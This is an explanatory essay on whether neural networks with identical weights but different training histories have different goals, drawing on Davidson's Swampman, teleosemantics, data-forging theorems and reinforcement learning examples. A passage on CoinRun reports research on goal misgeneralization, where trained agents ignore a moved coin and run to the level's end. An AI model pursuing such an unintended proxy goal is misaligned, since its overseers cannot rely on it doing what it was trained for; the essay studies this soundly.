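# Swampman Cases for AI: Do Networks with Identical Weights but Different Training Histories Have Different Goals?

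## What is Swampman, and what is the same case for a neural network?

Swampman is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about a creature that is physically identical to a living person but has none of that person's past. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced it in his 1987 essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Philosophers have since used it to test whether the contents of a mind depend on its history or only on its present make-up. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If two networks contain exactly the same numbers but acquired them in different ways, do they have the same goals? A goal here is an outcome that a system aims at, so that missing it counts as failure.

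In Davidson's story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insisted that the replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". In his view, it can't remember the house. It also can't mean *house* by the sound "house", because it never learned the sound in a setting that would give it that meaning. Davidson did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds, or have any thoughts.

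Davidson's essay uses the case to support his own theory, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes it as a potential objection to that theory. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1975 that what a word means depends partly on the surroundings in which the speaker learned it. On an imagined Twin Earth, where another liquid takes the place of water, a physical double of an Earth speaker would mean that liquid by "water". Davidson agreed, and thought Swampman showed more directly that two physically identical people can differ in what they think. He compared thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of burned skin may be indistinguishable even though only one was burned by the sun and is therefore sunburned. The sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and in the same way a thought can be a state of the brain even if its causes help make it the thought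 it is.

Davidson said outright that his argument didn't need science fiction like Swampman. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause a person to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". Without causal ties of this sort, nobody could work out what anyone else meant. His theory is therefore historical, because the past connects words with things, but it is not teleological, because it doesn't appeal to purposes. He also didn't rule out that an accidental or artificial object could think, and wrote in a footnote that Swampman simply needs time to acquire a causal history.

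The question of purpose came from discussions of biology, where in 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a population of rabbits that comes into existence by accident. He was arguing against Larry Wright's theory that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. On this theory, hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood is why animals have hearts. The hearts of Boorse's rabbits have no such explanation, but Boorse claimed that one could still say what they were for.

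Swampman also became a challenge to teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a mental state represents depends on functions, usually functions fixed by history. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, sets out the standard argument. Swampman would plan, deliberate and give thoughtful answers about his career, so he has representations, and he has no history of selection, so representation can't require one. Defenders of teleosemantics have replies, and some never found the example persuasive. In 1984, Ruth Garrett Millikan gave her own example of an accidental double and denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or intentions. As Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996), Davidson cared about the replica's missing personal learning, whereas she cared about its missing evolutionary ancestry. The two are harder to separate in a neural network, since training is the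 nearest thing it has to either.

### Weights, training and updates

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple linked units. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Positive weights strengthen the activity passed along and negative weights inhibit it (*Not Cheating on the Turing Test*, 2022). The architecture is the number of units and the pattern of links between them. Together, the architecture and weights determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

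The weights typically start as random numbers, and training changes them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the usual procedure for language models. The network receives some text with the continuation hidden and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then compares these probabilities with the real continuation, computes a measure of error called the loss, and makes a small change to the weights, called an update, to reduce it. Some models go through a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and the training program uses its scores to make further updates to the language model.

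In the simplest method, each update follows the rule

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

where the slope measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Take the smallest network possible, with a single weight *w*, whose output is *w* times its input. Let the loss be the squared difference between output and target, and the learning rate 0.05. Suppose *w* starts at 1, the input is 2 and the trainer wants 6. The network gives 2, the slope is −16, and the update raises *w* to 1.8. Now suppose a second network of the same design starts with *w* at 3, and its trainer wants 0 for the same input. It gives 6, the slope is 24, and the update lowers *w* to 1.8. Both networks now return 3.6 for an input of 2. One trainer was pushing towards 6 and the other towards 0, and the number 1.8 contains no record of either.

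Real networks can have billions of weights or more, but the separation works the same way. The saved weights are a file of numbers, and a computer needs only that file and the architecture to run the network, not the training data or any log of the updates. *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) studies Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published weights saved at many points between step 0, before any training, and step 143,000. Anyone can run the step 143,000 weights without the earlier ones.

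Weights can still carry clues about where they came from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models arose from independent random starting points. The tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs in one set of 21 models, and they helped to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derived from an earlier model. But the tests use only the numbers in the models, so if a file matched a famous model by pure accident, they would wrongly indicate that the two were related.

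### The case for networks

Take two networks, A and B, with the same architecture and exactly the same weights, and give them the same inputs. If *f* is the computation that the architecture performs, *θ* the weights and *x* an input, then

*θ*<sub>A</sub> = *θ*<sub>B</sub>, and so *f*(*x*, *θ*<sub>A</sub>) = *f*(*x*, *θ*<sub>B</sub>) for every *x*.

When a chatbot picks its words at random from the network's probabilities, those probabilities are the same for A and B. Only the origin of the weights differs, so A and B are an identical pair. The inputs must be the same because Putnam's twins differ in their surroundings as well as their pasts. With the inputs fixed, only the past could make a difference.

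Swampman's closest counterpart is the unselected twin, a network whose weights are identical to another's but arose by pure chance, with no training, copying or selection. For example, a random number generator might fill a file with numbers that happen to match the weights of a working chatbot exactly. This is far-fetched, but chance does produce some usable structure. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* reports that networks with random weights could do decimal addition and balance parentheses after researchers trained only the embedding layers, which translate between tokens and the network's internal numbers.

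An ordinary language model has a history, its training, so it is not a Swampman. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) brings up the thought experiment because language models did not evolve, which is a problem for any theory that ties content to biological evolution alone. Two networks with identical weights but different training histories isolate a narrower question, because everything about their present is the same.

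Pure chance is the most extreme way to make a network, and engineers have more practical ones. Copying duplicates a weight file, so the second network's weights come from the first network's training. Merging combines the weights of other networks, for example by averaging them. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. Chance discovery finds useful networks by drawing weights at random, as in *Neural Thickets*, which samples weights near those of an already trained model and keeps the best performers. Copying doesn't fit Davidson's story, because the replica has to resemble him by accident. The networks in *Neural Thickets* don't fit it either, because they are selected for their performance.

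### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks can behave identically and have different weights. Swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the weight file but leaves every output the same. Training can have a similar effect. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) compares networks that learned in the same environment from different random starting weights. When the starting weights were small, the networks developed very different internal representations but nearly the same pattern of similarities among them, so items close together in one network were close together in the other. When the starting weights were large, even the patterns of similarity differed. A distilled network usually behaves like its original but has different weights, because it learns to match the original's outputs rather than its weights. Anyone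 who thinks that goals depend on present organisation can accept that two such networks differ in their goals, but not that two networks with identical weights do.

Networks with identical weights can also differ in other numbers that many training programs store. A common one is momentum, a fading sum of recent slopes that keeps pushing the weights in the direction they were already moving. A network in ordinary use doesn't use these numbers, but they matter as soon as training resumes. The two small networks described earlier, with *w* at 1.8, had last slopes of −16 and 24. If both are then trained on an example they already get exactly right, with input 2 and target 3.6, the new slope is zero. But if the program retains nine-tenths of the previous slope, the first weight still jumps to 2.52 and the second drops to 0.72.

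So two networks with identical weights can behave identically in use and still diverge at the next update, because this stored training state may differ between them. If it does, the difference is a present trace of their different pasts, and we can take account of it without a historical theory of goals. The hard case is a pair with no such trace.

### Two views of what fixes a goal

Philosophers of biology had already disagreed about what gives a trait its function. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) distinguishes accounts that define function by the history of natural selection from accounts that define it by a trait's current causal properties. The same distinction applies to networks.

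On the historical, or etiological, view, a system's functions, contents or goals depend on what selection or training shaped its parts to do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this view to neural networks, arguing that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss during training. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* extends the view to whole models, arguing that a model that has only learned to predict the next token has the goal of producing probable text, while human feedback can give a model the goal of producing true answers.

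On the current-structure view, a system's goals depend only on which internal states it has now, how they interact, and what it would do in each situation. For instance, a desire might be any state that combines with beliefs to produce action in the right way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several accounts of belief and desire to language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with memories and plans written in English, and concludes that these agents have both beliefs and desires under a wide range of those accounts.

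The two views disagree about whether networks with identical weights can have different goals. Suppose that A had only next-token training, that B also had human feedback, and that their weights came out the same. Poland then moves its capital away from Warsaw, and both networks keep answering "Warsaw". On the historical view, A has succeeded because "Warsaw" is still the most likely continuation in human text, and B has failed because the answer is false. On the current-structure view, whatever counts as success for one network counts as success for the other. The views differ even more about an unselected twin. On the historical view it has no goals and so can neither succeed nor fail, whereas on the current-structure view it has every goal that its trained counterpart has. Both sides expect the same outputs from the two networks but disagree about which outputs are mistakes.

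### Individuals and consciousness

Whether A and B are one individual is a separate question. If they run on two machines, there is a clear sense in which there are two of them, just as Davidson and his replica would be two bodies. But two individuals can share a goal, and one individual can change goals, so counting individuals doesn't settle whether A and B have the same goal. Counting is also awkward for language models. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers the hardware, the weights and architecture, the deployed model and the single conversation as candidates for the self, and finds that each one dissolves on close examination. Even if that is right, we can still ask whether "Warsaw" was a mistake.

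Consciousness is also a separate question. A heart can fail to pump blood without feeling anything, so being able to fail at something does not require experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers find it plausible that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on inner physical properties at that moment. If they are right, and Davidson was conscious, then Swampman is conscious from the start, even if his thoughts are about nothing. Some historical theorists reject this view. Fred Dretske, for example, thought that experience depends on content and that content depends on history.

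The questions of sensation and content are connected in one way. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then presumably it seems to him that he is seeing something red, and that seeming is about something. Anyone who grants him the sensation therefore has a reason to grant him some content as well. This reason applies to a network only once someone has shown that it has sensations.

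## Can different training histories produce exactly the same weights?

Different training histories can produce exactly the same weights, as in the earlier example of two one-weight networks that both ended at 1.8. In larger networks, training on different data almost never leads to the same weights by accident, but it is easy to describe two reward rules that lead to exactly the same weights every time.

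### One weight

Those two networks started from different weights, but a difference in data can be enough by itself. Write the one-weight network as *y* = *wx*, with training data in pairs (*x*, *y*). Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, picks the *w* that makes the sum of the squared errors (*wx* − *y*)² as small as possible. At that point the slope of the sum, Σ2*x*(*wx* − *y*), is zero, and so

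*w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*².

Suppose one trainer has the data (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then Σ*xy* is 2 + 8 = 10 and Σ*x*² is 1 + 4 = 5, so *w* is 10/5 = 2. Another trainer has (1, 1) and (1, 3). Now Σ*xy* is 4 and Σ*x*² is 2, so *w* is again 2. The two datasets have no example in common. The first lies on the line *y* = 2*x*, while the second has two conflicting outputs for the same input, which the fitted model averages.

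Different datasets can easily give the same weight, because the formula reduces each one to the ratio of two sums. Infinitely many datasets have Σ*xy* equal to twice Σ*x*², and they all give a weight of 2.

Trainers of neural networks have no formula like this, so they make small updates to the weights instead. Suppose the loss on one example is ½(*wx* − *y*)², which has slope *x*(*wx* − *y*) with respect to *w*. At *w* = 0 the slope is −*xy*, so the examples (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, both move the weight to 0.2, so two trainers with different data have exactly the same model after one update.

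The agreement doesn't last if each trainer goes on using the same example:

| Training example | Slope at *w* = 0 | Slope at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | −1.8 |
| (2, 1) | −2 | −1.2 |
| (−1, −2) | −2 | −1.8 |

The second update takes the first weight to 0.38 and the second to 0.32. With more training they approach 2 and 0.5. The third example, (−1, −2), has the same slope as (1, 2) at every weight, *w* − 2. Training only on (1, 2) therefore gives the same weight after every update as training only on (−1, −2). Computers normally round positive and negative numbers in the same way, so the weights match exactly on a real machine too.

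An update can also erase the effect of all earlier training. With a learning rate of 1, training on (1, 2) changes *w* to *w* − (*w* − 2), which equals 2 whatever the starting value of *w*.

These coincidences depend on the model having only one adjustable number. Suppose we add a second, a bias *b*, so that the output is *wx* + *b*. The slope with respect to *b* is the error, and the slope with respect to *w* is the error times *x*. If another example gives the same two slopes, it has the same error and, unless that error is zero, the same *x* and *y*, so it is the same example. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, make this point for linear regression with any number of inputs.

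A model with *w* = 2 already gets (3, 6) and (5, 10) exactly right, so its error is zero and training on these examples doesn't change *w*. One trainer could stop there while another continued through a million more examples on the same line, and the weights would stay identical. This rarely happens with language models. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of 99.9% still has some error, so the next update changes its weights.

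### Different data in larger networks

Computer scientists took up this question because of privacy law. Under the European Union's data protection rules, people can ask a company to erase their data, and a network may have memorised some of it. Retraining from scratch without the data is expensive, so some engineers proposed adjusting the weights directly. They counted this as successful "unlearning" if the result was close to weights that retraining could have produced.

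*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this definition fails because different datasets, even ones that don't overlap, can produce the same weights. Suppose a company trained a network on someone's photograph but could have reached the same weights using data without it. By the definition, the company has already unlearned the photograph without changing the network. The paper compares the network to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, you can't tell from the finished castle whose brick was used.

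Their formal argument uses training logs. A log lists the weights at each step and the batch, the small group of examples, used for the next update. It is valid for a tolerance *ε* if repeating each update from the recorded weights gives weights within a distance *ε* of the next recorded weights. One dataset "forges" another if, for every exact log from the second dataset, there is a valid log with the same weights at every step but with batches from the first.

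When the tolerance is zero, Thudi and colleagues prove that two datasets forge each other if and only if they can produce the same weights. That is close to a restatement of the definition, and they say themselves that it adds little to their case about unlearning. Their more substantial theorems concern tolerances above zero. An update uses the average slope over a batch of *b* examples. If two datasets are random samples from the same source, the averages over large batches from either one will lie near the same expected value. The chance that an average misses this value by *ε* or more is at most

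*σ*² / (*bε*²),

where *σ*² measures how much the slopes vary from one example to the next. As the batches grow, this chance falls towards zero, and the probability that one dataset forges the other rises towards one. Thudi and colleagues go on to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that some completely separate dataset can forge.

They conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights". In their view, whether a network learned from a particular example is a fact about the process that produced the weights. This is consistent with the current-structure view of goals as well as the historical view. "Learned from this photograph" describes a past event, much as "sunburned" does, and a network's present goals need not depend on that event.

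These theorems also don't establish that an identical pair exists, because they cover every tolerance above zero but not zero itself. Thudi and colleagues reply that computers store numbers with limited precision, so weights that are similar enough become identical. This is right in the limit, but if *σ*² is 1 and *ε* is one ten-millionth, the formula gives no guarantee until each batch has more than 100 trillion examples. At any tolerance above zero, two very close numbers can still round differently, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3.

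Every check also restarts from the recorded weights, so the logs don't show how small errors would accumulate from one update to the next if someone actually trained a second network on the other dataset.

### How rare are exact matches?

Later work mostly suggests that such matches are hard to find. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a training step is provably unforgeable, meaning that no second set of examples leads to the same weights at that step. The conditions take little computation to check, and they held at every sampled step, including steps that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. Small errors also grew during training until the final models were noticeably different. In a talk about this work, Baluta called an unforgeable step "collision-resistant", a term from cryptography.

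Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, point out that this analysis covered only existing methods, which take their replacement examples from the original dataset. Examples from elsewhere might still match. Suliman and colleagues prove that, for batches of one, no two different examples give the same slopes for all the weights in a fully connected network, where every unit in a layer links to every unit in the next. The inputs can be any real numbers, as long as each label names a single category. The reason is similar to that for the model with a bias, where the slopes together reveal the input.

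Larger batches are different, because only the average slope matters and changes to one example can cancel changes to another. Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same slopes whenever

*db* > *d*₁(*d* + *b*),

where *d* is the number of inputs, *b* the batch size and *d*₁ the number of units in the first hidden layer. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. With 8 hidden units, a batch of 9 images is enough to satisfy the condition, and with 100 hidden units it takes 115. If the first hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, no batch size satisfies it, although the theorem doesn't show that matches are impossible in that case.

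Even where the altered batches exist, they may not contain valid images. An image file allows only 256 brightness levels per pixel, while the altered values can be any real numbers, including negative ones. Nobody has an efficient way to find an altered batch made up of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. They also tested earlier attempts at approximate matching. When every example in a batch had to change, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times as large as the ordinary noise of computer arithmetic. In the least precise number format tested, they were about 100 times as large.

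Dixit and colleagues use geometry to show how unlikely a match is when nobody is looking for one. In the one-weight model at *w* = 0, the examples with the same slope as (1, 2) form the curve *xy* = 2. A curve has no area, so a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it. Dixit and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear regression with any number of inputs, and for a network with one hidden layer. In both cases, as long as the original example has some effect on the weights, the exact matches have zero volume in the space of possible examples. If we accept near matches within a small tolerance *ε*, the share of the space they fill shrinks at least as fast as *ε*<sup>*d*</sup>, which is tiny with hundreds of inputs. Dixit and colleagues also prove weaker bounds for a broader class of models and for batches.

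One mismatched update can permanently separate two networks. Dixit and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model whose loss has two valleys, near −2 and 2. Training starts at 0.0001, almost exactly between them, and runs for 20 updates. With one dataset the weight ends up at −2, but when they change only the first example, from −0.5 to 0.2, it ends up at 2. If the loss has a single valley, training tends to shrink small differences. This is one reason the least-squares model is a poor guide to large networks, whose losses have many valleys.

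A counting argument shows that exact matches between large networks must exist. A billion weights of 16 bits each take up 16 billion bits, so there are 2<sup>16 billion</sup> possible weight files. Ten gigabytes of training data take up 80 billion bits, so there are 2<sup>80 billion</sup> possible datasets of that size. If the architecture, the starting weights and the training program are fixed, and the program has no randomness, each dataset leads to one weight file. There are far more datasets than files, so different datasets must sometimes lead to the same file. On average, at least 2<sup>64 billion</sup> datasets lead to each file that training can produce. Most of these datasets would be gibberish, but the argument still works without the gibberish as long as more datasets than weight files remain.

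Cryptographic hash functions are similar. They turn a file of any length into a short string, so some different files must share a string, but nobody has ever found two that do for the best of these functions. The counting argument therefore still supports Thudi and colleagues' conceptual point, since one coincidence is enough to show that weights don't determine the data that produced them. But it doesn't produce a pair of networks that anyone could examine.

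### The coin and the last square

We can deliberately build an identical pair by keeping the data the same and changing the rule for rewards. In reinforcement learning, a network (usually called an agent) takes actions in an environment, and the training program increases the probability of actions that led to reward.

Imagine a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles. A coin always lies on the last square, at the far right. One training program gives the agent 1 point for touching the coin, and another gives it 1 point for reaching the last square. Both programs end the level as soon as the agent gets the point. Everything else is the same, including the starting weights and the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices.

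The two programs will produce identical weights. They start with equal weights and the same seed, so both agents face the same level and make the same moves. The coin is on the last square, so one agent touches the coin exactly when the other reaches the last square, and both get the same rewards at the same moments. The update depends only on the current weights, what happened in the game and the rewards, so both networks receive the same update and their weights stay equal. The same reasoning applies to every later step. It also applies to momentum and any other numbers the program stores between updates, so no leftover training state distinguishes the two networks.

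The example comes from an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play a game called CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, with a reward of 10 for getting it and nothing for anything else. When they moved the coin, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

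Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and stated the ambiguity formally. *R* rewards getting the coin, and *R*′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The two are equal on the training levels and differ only once the coin moves. After 200 million time steps of training, their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A simple program that always moved right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance.

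Neither group needed to train a second agent with the other reward. If someone had done so under identical conditions, the second agent would have had the same weights and score as the first. The score doesn't settle what either agent would be aiming at.

The two rewards must be the same size and arrive at the same moment, and the levels must match. If the second program rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end at any height, an agent in mid-jump might receive its reward slightly before touching the coin, and the two runs would diverge. Matching the levels is easy in CoinRun because Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed it so that a given seed always generates the same level.

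The agent's own random choices also affect what it learns. In small simulations from the LessWrong post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, chance differences in early exploration sometimes led to very different behaviour. An action that happened to earn a high reward early on became more likely, which steered later learning towards it. Two runs with the same reward rule but different seeds could therefore end up behaving very differently.

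Finally, the hardware has to do its arithmetic in the same order. Computers round after each operation, so the order can change the result. In a common number format, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Training software often picks the fastest calculation method as it runs, and the choice can vary between runs. Suliman and colleagues measured the effect by repeating recorded updates of a small image classifier. On the same graphics processor, the repeated weights differed by about 10<sup>−8</sup> with this automatic choice switched on and matched exactly with it off. Between two different processor models, they differed by about 10<sup>−6</sup> even with it off.

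So identical training guarantees identical weights only if the engineers take ordinary precautions. An agent for a game like CoinRun can train on a single graphics processor, and anyone with the right settings could produce the coin pair.

The weights would stop matching if the coin lay halfway along one level and the agent touched it. The first program would give the reward at once and the second wouldn't, so the next updates would differ. Researchers have used such levels to make agents pursue the coin more reliably. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

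Someone might object that the coin pair doesn't really have two histories, because both agents played the same levels, made the same moves and received the same rewards. On this view, the programs differ only in what they would have rewarded on levels that never came up. The objection is reasonable, and the difference is certainly smaller than a difference in data. But the rewards also had different causes. One program issued each reward because it detected contact with the coin, and the other because it detected the agent's position. A historical theory can count these as different histories if it takes into account why the rewards arrived, but not if it considers only which rewards arrived and when. The objection doesn't apply to the trainers who used (1, 2) and (−1, −2), since their data differed at every step while their weights stayed identical.

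### The odds of a blind draw

That leaves the unselected twin, whose weights match a trained network's by pure chance. A 16-bit weight has 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible settings. If we fill in each bit by tossing a fair coin, the chance of matching one particular weight is 1 in 65,536. For a billion weights we multiply this chance by itself a billion times, which gives

2<sup>−16 billion</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−4.8 billion</sup>.

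The odds against a match would be a number with about 4.8 billion digits. Even a machine that had drawn a trillion complete networks every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10<sup>30</sup> draws, which would remove only about 30 of those digits. Drawing the weights from a bell curve, as engineers often do at the start of training, wouldn't help much either. Some settings would become more likely than others, but a billion separate weights would still have to match.

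We could loosen the criterion and accept any network that computes the same function. The order of the units in a hidden layer doesn't affect the output, and a layer of 1,000 units has about 10<sup>2,568</sup> possible orderings. But even a hundred such layers would reduce the exponent by only about 257,000. An unselected twin of any useful size is therefore possible in principle, but nobody will ever come across one.

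A very small network, however, could match a trained one by chance. Suppose a network has ten weights, each either +1 or −1, and takes a kind of weighted vote among ten inputs. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible settings, so ten coin tosses have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a trained network exactly. In 710 independent attempts, the chance of at least one match is about 50%. A person could make these attempts by hand in a few days, but someone who tossed until a match appeared and threw the other results away would have selected the network. A truly unselected twin would have to come from a draw that nobody checked before keeping it, and about one in every 1,024 such draws would match the trained network.

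## Why might a network's goals depend on how it was trained?

The two networks in the coin pair have the same weights and make the same moves, so any difference in their goals must come from their training histories. The main argument that history can matter in this way comes from the philosophy of biology, and it begins with what organs are for.

### Pumping and thumping

Every healthy heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise is useful, because doctors listen to it, but only pumping is what hearts are for. Hearts do both, so we can't explain this difference by listing what they do, but we can explain it by their history. Ancestral hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by moving blood, and the noise was a side effect. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected-effect function, meaning the effect that explains why animals went on having hearts.

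Larry Wright, whose theory Boorse attacked with his accidental rabbits, put the idea into a formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Wright wanted the formula to cover tools as well as organs, but it was too loose. Suppose a man grabs a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through him, so by the formula, letting the current through is what his grip is for. Wright accepted the counterexample and added that the effect must be some kind of advantage. Similarly, in one common neural network design, a unit that outputs zero for every training input also has a gradient of zero for its incoming weights, so training doesn't change them. The zero output persists because it prevents the weight changes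 that could end it, but preventing those changes isn't what the output is for.

Millikan and another philosopher, Karen Neander, dealt with such cases by requiring selection for a function. In 1991 Neander defined an organ's function, roughly, as whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors pass on their genes and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. The man's grip persists, but no process selected it.

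A trait can also lose a function it once had. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that natural selection favoured for flight, but nobody thinks they are malfunctioning when a penguin doesn't fly. Some historical theorists therefore count only recent selection when deciding what a trait is for. Engineers often train a network for one task and then for another, and on this view the network's function depends more on the later training.

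### Failing without ever having succeeded

Imagine a heart that has never pumped blood and never will. It is defective, but by what standard? Its own record contains no pumping to fall short of. The historical answer is that it belongs to a line of hearts that natural selection favoured for pumping, so it has that function and can't perform it. If a function were just something that a part is now disposed to do, this heart wouldn't have the function of pumping at all, and there would be nothing for it to fail at. (Ahistorical theories have other ways to make room for error, such as comparing a part with what is statistically normal.)

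The main advantage of explaining function by history is that it allows what a thing does to differ from what it is for. An individual thing may never do what it is for, but some of its predecessors must have done it. Natural selection could not have favoured hearts for pumping unless some hearts had pumped. For a network, the successes would have to come from earlier stages of its own training. An agent that never received a reward would have no selected-effect function, however much its programmers wanted it to win.

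The standard is also purely descriptive. Someone could train a network to write convincing scam emails, and it would be working properly whenever people fell for them. Saying it has this function doesn't imply that anyone should want it to succeed.

### Desires and learned movements

Hearts have functions, but we don't usually say that they want anything. David Papineau applied the same idea to desires to explain goals. If you want an ice cream and walk to the shop, you may end up with an ice cream, slightly worn shoes and less money, but you wanted only the ice cream. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau argues that a desire's satisfaction condition (what would satisfy it) is the effect that it is the desire's "biological purpose to produce". He means that some past process of selection favoured the ability to form desires of that type because they had that effect.

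The process can be evolution or learning within a single lifetime. When a pigeon learns to press a bar for food, it keeps pressing because pressing has brought it food. Papineau counts this as selection, so a desire that wasn't inherited can still have a purpose. This account could also apply to networks, which have no biological ancestors but do learn.

The theory has some awkward results. People often want sex without wanting babies, even though the babies may be what mattered to natural selection. It is also unclear what the theory implies about a desire that nobody has had before, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a wish to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars, wearing two carrots for horns. No process can have selected this desire for its effects, because it has never had any. Papineau could reply that we build new desires out of familiar concepts, which already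 have histories. A historical theorist would need a similar reply for a chatbot that receives a request nobody has made before.

Fred Dretske explains representation by how learning shapes the causes of movement. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Through learning, a brain state that occurs when the light is on comes to cause the pressing. The light then explains why the rat presses now, and the learning explains why that brain state causes pressing rather than freezing. On Dretske's theory, the state represents the light because learning made it a cause of the pressing, and did so because the state indicated the light. An accidental duplicate of the rat would press the lever too, but learning would not explain why, because the duplicate never went through it.

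Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's criteria for agency to artificial systems. Networks trained by reinforcement learning meet these criteria, as do networks trained by supervised learning, in which a program compares each output with a correct answer, since both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin nevertheless counts only the reinforcement learners as agents. In reinforcement learning, an output can lead to reward by changing the situation the system faces next, and training produces systems that use this to gain reward over a whole episode. The agents in the coin pair qualify because an early jump leads to reward only by making it possible to reach the coin later.

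### What an update keeps

The transfer to networks is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent in a video game comes to a gap, where it can either jump or walk. It has one weight, *θ*, and it jumps with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*θ*</sup>).

At *θ* = 0 this is 50%. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, with a learning rate of 1, the update after a jump is

new *θ* = *θ* + reward × (1 − *p*).

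If the agent jumps, lands safely and gets a reward of 1, *θ* rises to 0.5 and the probability of jumping to 62%. A second rewarded jump raises *θ* to about 0.88 and the probability to about 71%. If jumping had earned nothing, *θ* would have stayed at zero. The agent has a stronger tendency to jump because jumping led to reward. A historical theory relies on this kind of explanation, and on that theory the weight's function is to get the agent across the gap.

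In a larger network, a reward strengthens whatever the agent did beforehand, including actions that didn't help. If the agent hopped pointlessly at the start of the level, the reward makes the hop more likely too. A historical theorist can treat the hop like the thump of the heart, which accompanies the pumping of blood but doesn't cause it. The hop didn't contribute to the agent's success, so on this view the weights behind it aren't for hopping.

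Next-token training is a little different, because the training program uses the slope of the loss to find a better weight rather than finding one by chance. When the one-weight network moved from 1 to 1.8, the value 1.8 had not yet been used in any prediction. A new weight can acquire a function only afterwards, by helping to keep the loss low on later examples and remaining in place through the updates that follow.

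Writers disagree about how closely training resembles natural selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts it as selection but raises the objection that the gradient biases the variation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a single strong selection among random starting weights, with no new variation afterwards. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and B.A. Levinstein grant that the changes aren't random but argue that this doesn't matter, because an optimisation process still supplies a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Another problem is that a network doesn't reproduce. Justin Garson has proposed that selection requires only that some things last while others don't, without any copying, which would let a single network qualify.

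### What a language model might be for

If weights get their function from reducing the loss, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, then everything in a language model seems to be for predicting text. But they add that a model may need to keep track of the world to predict well. For example, some grasp of physics helps a model guess the next word of a physics textbook. Training could then select weights for tracking physical facts, because tracking them improves prediction.

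Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that next-token training can produce functions that involve the world. A model trained on texts in a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing would presumably predict those texts well, yet there would be nothing in the world for its weights to track. This shows that training on prediction doesn't have to produce functions that involve the world, but not that it never does. On a historical theory, the answer depends on what reduced the loss in the actual training run. If the training texts included real physics textbooks, tracking physics may well have helped reduce it.

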